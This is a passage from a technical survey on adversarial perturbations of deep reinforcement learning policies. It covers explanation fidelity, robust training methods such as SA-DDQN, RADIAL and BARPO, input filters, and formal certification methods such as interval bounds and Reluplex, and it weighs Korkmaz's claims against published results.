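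The fidelity of a tree is the share of states, usually those that arise during play, in which it chooses the same action as the network. In both versions of the braking example, the tree "brake if there is a pedestrian" has 100% fidelity on ordinary drives but zero fidelity on scenes with a pedestrian and $n=-1$. An explanation can therefore have perfect fidelity on visited states and still omit a feature or be too narrow. Also reporting fidelity on slightly perturbed states would show whether the explanation holds beyond the visited ones.

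The tree's inputs also limit what it can reveal. One VIPER experiment used a variant of Atari Pong with a symbolic state, made up of quantities such as the ball's position instead of pixels. A faint pixel pattern could not appear in that tree, even if it affected the decisions of a pixel-based policy.

If engineers run the tree in place of the network, this problem disappears, because the tree then makes the decisions and describes them exactly. With camera input, however, something must first convert the image into positions. If another deep network does this, an invisible perturbation can still make it output the wrong position. The tree would then correctly show how the decision followed from that position, but its explanation would misdescribe the scene.

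### What counts as understanding

Ilyas and colleagues doubt that an explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that relies on non-robust features. The braking rule shows why, but it also shows that their doubt depends heavily on what "meaningful" means. "It brakes when $0.6v+0.8n$ exceeds 0.5" is a complete and correct explanation. It refers to a pattern that nobody can see unaided, but people understand many things that they need instruments to detect. Someone can measure this pattern, display it with more contrast and describe how it affects the vehicle.

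On this view, sensitivity makes it harder to explain decisions in everyday concepts, but not to explain them mechanistically, by describing how the network computes them. The edits to the CoinRun agent are the best support for this view in this section, because they show that researchers can use a mechanistic account of a policy to predict new failures. The fake ball in Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment is also consistent with it, since people can understand a policy that follows whatever the network detects as a ball, even when the policy fails. However, neither case involved a feature that people cannot see.

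*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation to be interpretable to people, testable in controlled experiments, and precise enough to let someone intervene in the network's behaviour. An invisible pattern that has been measured can meet the last two requirements. Whether it meets the first depends partly on how many such patterns there are. A rule with two terms is easy to follow, but one with thousands of faint patterns, each with a different effect on different screens, would not help people much, even if it were correct.

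The classifier results give some support to this more pessimistic view. Gradient maps can change completely between images that look alike, and the averaged gradients in Cui and colleagues' classifier needed dozens of directions in a single layer. There is little direct evidence for policies, and most of the failed or incomplete explanations concern visible features, such as a displayed score, the location of a tunnel or a coin that happened to lie at the end of a level. An explanation can miss these because people guess wrongly about which visible feature matters.

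An experiment on Pong could separate the two views. Researchers would write a rule that predicts the policy's moves from the positions of the ball and paddles, then perturb the screen by one grey level and count how often the rule fails. Next, they would replace the true positions in the rule with the network's internal estimates. If the rule then predicted the perturbed moves, the perturbations would have distorted those estimates, and the everyday explanation would need only a small correction. If the rule still failed, they would add internal features one at a time, choosing them on some screens and testing them on others. The results would favour the mechanistic view if a handful of features were enough to predict moves on new screens, and Korkmaz's view if each new screen required more features.

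## Training policies to be less sensitive

If sensitivity to invisible changes makes a policy hard to explain, engineers can try to train policies without it. The results would also be evidence about the learned-feature step. Ilyas and colleagues hold that non-robust features help a network find the right answer, so a policy that stops using them should play worse. If a policy ignored tiny changes and still played equally well, good play would not depend on those features.

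Some methods let an attacker perturb the observations during training, so that the policy learns from the situations its mistakes lead to. SA-DDQN and RADIAL, the two methods in Korkmaz's experiments, instead add a penalty to the training loss.

### Two penalties for changing a decision

Huan Zhang's group published SA-DDQN in 2020. It trains on the Bellman equation in the usual way, but each sampled state $s$ also adds a term to the loss, which Korkmaz gives in the 2023 paper:

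$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the policy prefers on the original screen, $B(s)$ is the set of perturbed screens within the norm bound, and $c$ is a positive constant. The inner part finds the perturbed screen on which some other action scores highest relative to $a^*$. If the result is positive, a perturbation within the bound can change the policy's action.

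Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 0.7 and "down" has 0.2, and the worst perturbation changes these to 0.5 and 0.4. The term is then −0.1. With $c=1$, training can lower the loss by widening the gap until "up" leads by 1 even under the worst perturbation. After that, the term stays at −1 and has no further effect.

$B(s)$ contains too many screens to try them all during training. A gradient search finds a harmful one, though perhaps not the worst. Another method is to calculate upper and lower limits on the Q-values that hold for every screen in $B(s)$, but these usually overstate how much a perturbation can change the Q-values.

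RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, uses such limits. For the action $a$ in a training sample and each alternative $\hat a$, it calculates

$$Q_{\text{diff}}=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,\hat a)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{OV}=\max\big(0,\ Q^{\text{upper}}(s,\hat a)-Q^{\text{lower}}(s,a)+\tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}\big),$$

and adds the product $\mathcal{OV}\cdot Q_{\text{diff}}$ to the loss. (Korkmaz's paper prints the subtraction in $Q_{\text{diff}}$ the other way round. That would make the penalty zero whenever $a$ is the policy's preferred action, so it is presumably a slip.)

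Suppose that perturbations can move any Q-value in the Pong example from Mnih and colleagues by up to 0.5. When the ball is close, "up" is worth 0.7 and "down" −0.9. The lower limit for "up" is 0.2 and the upper limit for "down" is −0.4, so the overlap term is $-0.4-0.2+0.8=0.2$ and the penalty is $0.2\times1.6=0.32$. When the ball is far away and the values are 0.70 and 0.68, the two ranges almost coincide, but the penalty is only about $0.99\times0.02=0.02$. RADIAL therefore mainly penalizes sensitivity in states where the choice of action matters.

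SA-DDQN trains the network to give the preferred action a lead of $c$ even where two actions are worth the same, which is only possible if the Q-values become less accurate. This may partly explain why adversarially trained policies learn inaccurate and inconsistent Q-values, a finding Korkmaz cites from earlier work. It would then be a mistake to read those values as the policy's estimate of what each action is worth.

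*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) summarises the PPO versions of SA and RADIAL. The SA version penalises the largest change a perturbation can cause in the action probabilities, even if that change is harmless. The RADIAL version calculates the PPO loss as if perturbations always made good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible.

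In the original experiments, SA-DDQN policies scored well under PGD perturbations, and the method's guarantee applies to changes of up to 1/255 per input. But in 2021 Korkmaz used the Carlini-Wagner method to find smaller changes that switched the policies' actions. These must have come from states the guarantee did not cover, because a valid proof for a state rules out any such change there. The result is compatible with a good score under PGD, since Korkmaz required only that the action switch, whether or not the score fell.

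### The cost in normal play

Adversarial training often makes policies worse at their ordinary task. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured this in four simulated movement tasks. They trained policies with standard PPO and with a version that uses the strongest adversary they could find, then attacked the policies in six ways. The table gives each method's average return without an attack and under the attack that reduced it most.

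| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

The adversarially trained policies did better under attack in every task, but their return without attack was 32% to 72% lower. One would expect this kind of loss if the policies had stopped using helpful non-robust features.

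Li and colleagues argue instead that training may fail to find a policy that is both optimal and robust, even when one exists. They consider only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged, and earlier theory shows that such a policy always exists under this restriction. Training improves a policy in small steps until no small step helps, which can happen far from the best policy. A strong adversary lowers the training objective wherever the policy is fragile, so training gets stuck when every path to a better policy passes through fragile ones. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution.

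To test this, they weakened the adversary. In their method, BARPO, the adversary chooses the perturbation that most changes the action probabilities instead of the one that most reduces the total reward, and the training also includes some of the standard objective. Without an attack, the resulting policies scored higher than standard PPO in Hopper and Walker2d, and only 4% lower in HalfCheetah and 7% lower in Ant. Their worst returns under attack were 1,340 in Hopper, 2,699 in Walker2d, 3,181 in HalfCheetah and 2,825 in Ant, all higher than with the strongest adversary.

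So the training process seems to have caused most of the drop in performance, and playing well in these tasks doesn't require the sensitivity that BARPO removed. That is evidence against counting this part of the sensitivity among the "foundational limitations" that Korkmaz mentions. But the BARPO policies still lost 34% to 64% of their return under the worst attack. The observations in these tasks are also short lists of joint positions and speeds, so the policies had no faint image patterns to give up. Atari policies take images as input, so they might lose more performance if they were made less sensitive.

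### Robustness depends on the attacker

Andam and colleagues propose a method called Advis, which estimates how a policy would do under attack without attacking it. The policy plays normally while the software records its actions. For each action, the software then uses limits on the network's outputs, much as RADIAL does, to calculate how likely the action would have been under a harmful perturbation. The ratio of this probability to the normal one is multiplied over the $T$ steps of a recorded run $\tau$:

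$$\rho(\tau)=\prod_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)},\qquad \hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i).$$

If a run has three steps with ratios of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.1, its weight is their product, 0.792, and a return of 100 counts as 79.2. The average of these weighted returns over $N$ runs, $\hat J$, estimates the return under attack. Training either raises $\hat J$ directly or reduces the gap between it and the normal return.

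The product can reflect errors that build up over several steps, whereas the SA and RADIAL penalties treat each state separately. But it becomes unstable over long runs, since a ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of play and increase the perturbation size gradually. All the data also come from undisturbed play, so the estimate rests on very little data if an attack would push the robot into a position it almost never reaches otherwise.

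Andam and colleagues' evaluation may matter more than their method. The strongest attackers are networks trained to choose perturbations that reduce the policy's total return, and their success depends on their training settings. The evaluation tried 432 settings of one kind of attacker against six defences. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another, so a defence can look robust just because nobody tuned an attacker to it. Andam and colleagues ended up using 2,328 attackers per policy, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

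The next table gives the worst returns from both groups' tests at the same perturbation sizes. WocaR trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return, and BAR-PPO is the PPO version of BARPO.

| Method | Hopper, 2025 | Hopper, 2026 | Walker2d, 2025 | Walker2d, 2026 | HalfCheetah, 2025 | HalfCheetah, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 1,286 | 1,129 | 997 | 401 | 1,443 | 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 993 | 859 | 426 | 543 | 1,327 | 4,028 |
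| WocaR | 1,171 | 596 | 1,064 | 185 | 2,270 | −89 |
| BAR-PPO | 1,340 | – | 2,699 | – | 3,181 | – |
| Advis | – | 1,569 | – | 2,155 | – | 4,111 |

In HalfCheetah, WocaR was the best of the three older methods in 2025 and the worst in 2026. One likely reason is that Andam and colleagues tested each method alone, while WocaR normally includes an SA penalty. Using more attackers can't explain why SA and RADIAL did so much better in 2026, so how the defences were tuned must also matter. BAR-PPO and Advis each came first in tests run by their inventors, and neither group tested the other's method.

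Advis had the highest worst return in all three tasks, but its lead over RADIAL in HalfCheetah is far smaller than the spread between episodes. In Hopper it had the lowest normal return of the six methods tested, 2,600 compared with 3,555 for SA, so training a policy to be less sensitive can still lower its return in normal play.

The remaining sensitivity depends heavily on the task. RADIAL lost less than 1% of its normal return in HalfCheetah but 75% in Hopper. A fall ends the episode in Hopper but not in HalfCheetah, so a few wrong actions can reduce the return far more in Hopper.

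### Filters in place of retraining

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tests ways of cleaning the policies' input without changing the policies themselves. The benchmark covers a lunar lander with eight input numbers and a highway-driving task with 25. It combines six trained agents, four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence settings, for a total of 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes. The score is the average return over a range of perturbation sizes, divided by the return without an attack or defence.

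PGD lowered the SAC-trained lander's score to 0.590, and averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.752. Other filters lowered scores more than the attacks did. Under FGSM, the DQN lander scored 0.793 without a defence, 0.547 with a filter that rounded its observations, and −2.018 with a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones.

The benchmark also shows that a policy can keep its score under attack without being good. The PPO driving agent scored 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence in the results table, which suggests that it hardly uses its observations. The PPO lander scored above 1 under attack because it was already weak and the perturbations sometimes helped. Mohan and colleagues note this problem with the lander. They leave adversarial training for future work, so the benchmark can't yet show whether retraining works better than a simple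 filter.

### Where the sensitivity goes

Korkmaz argues that adversarial training moves a policy's sensitivity instead of removing it. The earliest evidence comes from the small perturbations that switched SA-DDQN policies' actions. Korkmaz used a Fourier transform to split each of them into waves. Waves with a low spatial frequency are broad changes in brightness, and those with a high frequency are fine detail. If $\mathcal F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with $u$ cycles in one direction and $v$ in the other, the energy at frequency $f$ is

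$$\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{\max\{u,v\}=f}\left|\mathcal F(u,v)\right|^2.$$

In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for policies with standard training. Korkmaz takes this as a sign that adversarially trained policies are more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

A simpler possibility is that training only makes the policy less sensitive to high frequencies. Suppose a linear policy responds to a fine pattern with strength 10 and to a broad one with strength 2. The smallest perturbation that switches its action has $100/104$, or 96%, of its energy in the fine pattern. If training reduces the response to the fine pattern to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, that share drops to $1/5$, or 20%, and the perturbation has to be 4.6 times as large. It has shifted to low frequencies even though the policy is no more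 sensitive to them than before. To distinguish this from an actual increase in sensitivity to low frequencies, one would have to apply the same broad change to both policies.

The 2024 paper applies RA-NLD to SA-DDQN policies for four games. RA-NLD finds the direction that best summarises a policy's sensitivity over many states. Korkmaz reports that the resulting patterns are more concentrated than under standard training, lie in different parts of the screen, and have Fourier transforms that are spread more smoothly and evenly. A compact patch several pixels wide would reconcile these findings with the 2021 result, because its spectrum is smooth but still favours low frequencies, whereas a single bright pixel has equal energy at every frequency.

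Korkmaz also recorded how the size of the gradient varied from state to state. In RoadRunner and Freeway, it varied much more for the adversarially trained policy, which Korkmaz calls "extreme instability". But the plotted gradients are standardised, so they seem to show variation around each policy's own average. For example, if a standard policy's gradient stays between 9 and 11 while an adversarially trained one's is usually 0.1 and occasionally 2, the adversarially trained policy has larger relative swings but is less sensitive in every state. This pattern would not be surprising, because the gradient that RA-NLD uses shrinks when one action is clearly ahead. SA-DDQN widens that lead wherever it can, so the states where it fails to do so should stand out.

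Adversarially trained policies also keep some of the sensitivity found in policies with standard training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* takes sensitive directions from policies with standard training and adds them to the observations of adversarially trained ones. The impact was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner. These directions should have done little harm if the two kinds of policy were sensitive to completely separate patterns. RA-NLD shows only the leading direction, which may change even if the policy remains sensitive to other directions.

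The experiment sets the length of the perturbation by how much random noise a policy tolerates, rather than by the 1/255 bound that SA-DDQN trains against. The transfer results therefore show that the benefits of this training may not extend much beyond what it was designed to do, but they don't show that it failed at that.

### Ordinary image changes

In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz makes a stronger claim, that policies with standard training are more robust to ordinary image changes than adversarially trained ones. The main table gives the impact of six such changes in two games, at strengths that had already ruined the scores of standard policies.

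| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
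| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These results don't support the claim. Of the 36 impacts, 32 are above 0.95, so the policies failed almost completely in nearly every test, and there was little room for the robust ones to do worse. Impact was lower for SA-DDQN than for standard training in five of the 12 comparisons and higher in four. The only very large difference favours SA-DDQN. Blur had almost no effect on its BankHeist policy, while the standard policy lost nearly all of its score.

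A second experiment, which varies the strength of the changes, supports the claim much better. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 grey levels, the adversarially trained policy's performance collapsed, while the standard policy played about as well as before. An increase of 3.1 levels is about three times the change that SA-DDQN trains against, and few people would notice it. Korkmaz also varied contrast, rotation and compression, and reports that adversarially trained policies were less robust than standard ones over a wide range of settings.

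The brightness result provides a comparison missing from the Fourier analysis. Brightening the whole screen equally is the lowest-frequency change possible, and the robust policy tolerated less of it than the standard policy did, so its sensitivity to low frequencies had really increased. One possible explanation is that the standard policy responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, which blur removes but uniform brightening leaves unchanged, while the robust policy adds up brightness over an area. Brightening changes that total a lot, and blur changes it little. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur in BankHeist fits this explanation. RADIAL's policy was as vulnerable to blur as the standard one, so the shift may be specific to SA-DDQN.

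The 2023 results therefore justify concluding only that training against tiny changes to individual pixels can make a policy more fragile to some larger, smoother changes. Korkmaz uses these results to argue that pixel norms are a poor definition of robustness. The brightness result is good evidence for that, since people barely notice a change in brightness that makes the policy collapse.

### Are robust policies easier to read?

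Adversarial training has an unintended effect on the gradient maps of image classifiers. These maps normally look like noise, but after adversarial training they are sparse and tend to follow the shapes and outlines of objects. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for the sparsity in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier with weights $w$. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the most it can change the score is

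$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Training against this attacker therefore favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum. Suppose that two pixels both indicate the class, with signals of 1 and 0.5, and that the weights must satisfy $w_1+0.5\,w_2=1$. Keeping the sum of squares small, as ordinary weight decay does, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Keeping the sum of absolute values small gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1 instead of 1.2. The classifier then ignores the weaker pixel, which disappears from the gradient map.

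Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the number of training examples and neurons grows, and the perturbation size and weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Where several classifiers share that loss, training selects one that minimises

$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

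The integral is the sum of absolute gradient values, averaged over the data; $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures the network's complexity; and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to perturbation size. The theorem does not cover deep networks, and it applies to a method closely related to adversarial training that is identical to it only for certain loss functions.

Their experiments suggest the effect is more general. In deep classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against larger perturbations produced smaller and sparser gradients. One measure of sparsity counts the gradient values below a threshold, and this count would also rise if the whole gradient shrank. But a second measure, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, showed the same trend. Weight decay did not increase this second measure, and neither did training against perturbations with a limited overall length,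 as the theory predicts.

Robust training should help with explanations for another reason. In the earlier example, where the policy's margin was $(x_1-0.5)+5\,(x_2-0.2)$, the background pixel $x_2$ dominated the gradient map although it never varied in normal play. Adversarial training would reduce that pixel's weight, because a perturbation of $\varepsilon$ per input can change the margin by $6\varepsilon$, and $5\varepsilon$ of that comes from the background. Removing the background term would not affect the policy's performance in normal play, and the map would then show only the height of the ball, which is the correct explanation.

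The maps of policies partly agree with the classifier results. Both RA-NLD and KMAP, which blanks one pixel at a time, show more concentrated patterns after adversarial training. Korkmaz treats these patterns as non-robust features that survived the training, while researchers on classifiers treat sparse maps as easier to read. Both can be right, since a sparse map can still highlight something irrelevant. For example, the regular grid in KMAP's map of the adversarially trained Freeway policy is sparse but doesn't look like anything in the game. Lunk and colleagues' theorem explains why few pixels should matter, but it doesn't explain why those pixels should belong to objects.

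The two kinds of map also measure different things. A classifier's map is the gradient for a single photograph, so it can trace the outline of the dog in it. RA-NLD combines gradients from many screens on which the objects have moved, so a ball that crosses the whole screen can't leave a clear outline. A policy's gradients could be readable on every screen even if its principal direction isn't. The evidence from policies therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the evidence from classifiers. A direct comparison would require calculating gradient maps for a standard and a robust policy on the same recorded screens, then moving the highlighted objects to see which policy's map better predicts its actions.

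Even if robust policies turned out to be easier to interpret, their gradient maps would explain only their own decisions. A standard policy for the same game may choose the same moves for different reasons, so the robust policy's gradients are not evidence of which features the standard policy uses.

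## Formal proofs about what a policy will do

A certificate covers every perturbation within a stated norm bound, whereas an experiment can miss harmful ones. Only a certificate could therefore overturn one part of Korkmaz's claim, that good behaviour on tested states guarantees little about nearby states.

### Guarantees about actions, rewards and safety

The simplest guarantee concerns one decision. If $B(s)$ is the set of all perturbed versions of a state $s$ within the norm bound, an action guarantee is a proof that

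$$\arg\max_a Q(\hat s,a)=a^*\quad\text{for every }\hat s\in B(s).$$

The proof involves only the network and one input. It does not depend on the rules of the game or on what happens next. (Where actions are continuous, as in most robots, almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, so a proof can only limit the size of the change.)

A reward guarantee is a proof that the total reward stays above a stated level, whatever perturbations the policy receives. If every action in a recorded game has an action guarantee, perturbations cannot alter the game, so the score stays the same. If some actions lack one, the proof has to cover where each alternative action would lead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), who introduced SA-DDQN in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, consider this impractical. With $m$ possible actions in each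 of $n$ states without an action guarantee, there are $m^n$ games to play through, or about 3.5 billion for three actions and 20 states. (The paper prints $n^m$, presumably a slip.) The true number may be higher, because the alternative games can reach more states without a guarantee.

A general theorem in the same paper avoids the search but is very weak. It limits the loss of reward to $\alpha$ times the largest change that a perturbation can cause in the action probabilities, with

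$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit only if the probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. If a policy always takes the action with the largest Q-value, changing that action drops its probability from 1 to 0, so the theorem gives no useful limit once a single action can change.

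A safety guarantee is a proof that the controlled system, started from any permitted state, never enters an unsafe one. It is usually harder to obtain than a reward guarantee, which may cover only an average over games or a particular set of starting states. A safety guarantee also requires a model of how the system moves.

A vehicle on a line shows what such a proof involves. The vehicle is at position $p$, there is a wall at 1, and the position sensor is wrong by an error $e$ of at most 0.1. At each step, the controller moves the vehicle half of the way from its measured position to 0.6. The next position is

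$$p'=p+0.5\,\big(0.6-(p+e)\big)=0.5p+0.3-0.5e.$$

From any position between 0 and 0.9, the vehicle moves in one step to a position between 0.25 and 0.80. The new position is still between 0 and 0.9, so the same result applies to every later step, and checking one step is enough to prove that the vehicle never hits the wall.

The controller's action changes with every sensor error, so no guarantee that the action stays the same can hold, but the system is still safe. The safety proof relies on a simple formula for the controller and a simple description of the sensor. For a policy that uses a camera, a similar proof would require a description of every image the camera might produce at each position.

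### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of the methods for proving which action a policy will choose. It gives each input a range instead of a single value, then calculates the range of every later quantity, layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the final range for the preferred action's lead over each alternative contains only positive values.

Consider a policy with two actions and two inputs, where the preferred action leads by

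$$g(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1).$$

The function relu keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. At $x=(0.5,0.5)$ the lead is 1. If a perturbation can move each input by 0.3, both inputs range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Both $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ range from −0.6 to 0.6.
2. After relu, each term ranges from 0 to 0.6.
3. The lead is therefore at least $1-0.6-0.6=-0.2$.

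The policy always keeps its action here, but the negative lower bound cannot prove this because it allows for the lead falling below zero. When $x_1-x_2$ is positive, $x_2-x_1$ is negative and its relu is zero, so the two terms are never both 0.6, and the lead's true minimum is $1-0.6=0.4$. Interval bounds do not account for this link between the terms, so they can certify this state only for changes of less than 0.25 per input, although the action is safe for any change below 0.5.

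A linear network of any depth does not have this problem, because its layers multiply out into one weighted sum, and interval bounds on a weighted sum are exact if the inputs vary independently. ReLU units prevent the layers from being combined this way. In a deep network, each layer also starts from ranges that earlier layers have made too wide, so even a very robust policy may have no certificate.

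A better method replaces each relu with straight-line limits. Between −0.6 and 0.6, $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ never exceeds $0.5z+0.3$. In the example, $z$ is $x_1-x_2$ in one term and its negative in the other, so the two limits add up to

$$(0.5z+0.3)+(-0.5z+0.3)=0.6.$$

The lower bound on the lead is then 0.4, which is exact. Such convex relaxations are rarely exact in a large network, but they usually come closer than intervals because they preserve information about how later quantities depend on earlier ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, interval bounds take about twice as much computation as running the network normally. The combined method they use takes a few times as much, and the tightest relaxations can be slower by a few orders of magnitude.

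Some methods use such limits to choose actions. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value under perturbation and chooses the action with the highest one. If "up" could be worth anything from 0.1 to 0.9 and "left" anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the policy would go left. In simulation, this policy had fewer collisions than the ordinary one when its observations were perturbed. However, the bounds apply only to the network's own Q-value estimates, so they do not help if those estimates are wrong on the unperturbed input.

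### Exact proofs and their cost

In the example, an exact proof needs two cases. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second relu is zero and the lead is $1-(x_1-x_2)$, which is at least 0.4. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped. Each case is easy because everything in it is linear.

A proof about a network with $n$ ReLU units may have to cover $2^n$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. An algorithm that could always do it in time that grows only as a power of the network's size would therefore give similarly fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, for which nobody has found one. The non-convexity mentioned in Korkmaz's abstract makes these proofs harder, whereas it is easy to prove things about a linear policy, even one that is just as sensitive.

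Reluplex, the algorithm in the 2017 paper, does not always run into the worst case. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and repairs violated ReLU conditions one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. After it had split about 10% of the units, the tightened ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

Katz and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 relu units. Each network scores five recommendations, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The results were mixed:

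- For 42 networks, Reluplex proved two properties, which together say that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead.
- For 41 of the 45 networks, it proved a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It ran out of time on the other four, and the whole test took about 110 hours.
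- It found violations of another property in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable.
- One property, that a particular network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, was too hard to decide in the time allowed.

These proofs cover whole regions of possible encounters instead of the states near one recorded state. They still concern only the networks' recommendations, and proving that the aircraft never collide would also require a model of how both aircraft move. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues monitor and correct the rounding errors but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

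Researchers can write a property such as "another aircraft is directly ahead" in terms of five named inputs. It is much harder to use 28,224 pixel values to specify all the Pong screens on which the ball is high. For policies that take pixels as input, researchers therefore usually prove that small changes to a particular screen do not change the action, which is easier to state.

### Did Korkmaz break a certified policy?

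In 2021, Korkmaz found that changes of less than 1/255 per input switched the actions of SA-DDQN policies in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. These results seem to contradict formal proofs about what a policy will do. Korkmaz concluded that the Carlini-Wagner method can overcome the certified defence at its own bound.

But SA-DDQN is a training method, and each certificate applies to a particular network in a particular state. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of each policy with a gradient search for harmful perturbations (PGD) and another with a convex relaxation. The table gives each version's reported average score without and with a ten-step PGD attack, and the share of its actions they could certify at 1/255 over 50 episodes.

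| Game | PGD version, scores | PGD version, certified | Relaxation version, scores | Relaxation version, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0, 21.0 | 0% | 21.0, 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9, 23.7 | 0% | 30.0, 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245, 1,006 | 0% | 1,235, 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032, 20,402 | 0% | 44,638, 44,732 | 47.5% |

The PGD version never lost a point in Pong, with or without the attack, but none of its actions were certified. They may have been safe, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. Training with the relaxation produces a network with tight bounds, so the method succeeds partly by making the network easier to analyse.

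In RoadRunner, more than half of the relaxation version's actions had no certificate, so perturbations that switch some of them are consistent with the certificates. In BankHeist, only about one action in 62 had no certificate, but a search through a whole game could well find a few that a tiny change can switch.

Freeway is the difficult case, because Zhang and colleagues certified all the actions there. The two results would conflict if Korkmaz had switched an action of the same network in a state for which it had a certificate. There are several ways in which this may not have happened:

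- Korkmaz may have used the PGD version, which had no certified actions at all.
- Even with the same method, training a new policy produces different weights, and certificates for one network don't apply to another.
- The perturbed states may not have occurred in the 50 test episodes.
- The paper gives the share as 1.000, which could hide a few exceptions. If the 50 episodes contained 100,000 decisions, up to about 50 of them could lack a certificate.

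Either calculation could also be mistaken, for example if the two papers scaled pixel values differently. Calculating the bounds for Korkmaz's network in one of the Freeway states would settle the matter. If the bounds rule out a change of action and the perturbation still causes one, the proof or its implementation contains an error.

Based on the published figures, there is no conflict in RoadRunner or BankHeist, and none has been demonstrated in Freeway. Korkmaz's result shows that training for certified robustness does not make every action robust, but it does not show that a valid certificate failed.

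Zhang and colleagues point out that even their complete Pong certificates guarantee the score only for the games they tested. Each new game starts from a random position, and checking every possible start would be impractical. The guarantee step therefore holds in a weaker form for this policy. Good behaviour on a tested state guarantees the same action on every screen within one grey level of it, but not on screens from untested games.

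### Guarantees from added noise

Another approach, called smoothing, gives proofs about a policy whose observations contain random noise. Noise blurs the difference between an ordinary observation and a slightly perturbed one, so a small perturbation cannot greatly change the policy's average behaviour. This works for any network, however large, because the proof doesn't follow the calculation inside it.

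Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use this idea for action guarantees. They average each Q-value over many noisy copies of the state and choose the action with the highest average. If the Q-values always lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, the action cannot change for any perturbation with an overall length below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q_1-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q_2-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right].$$

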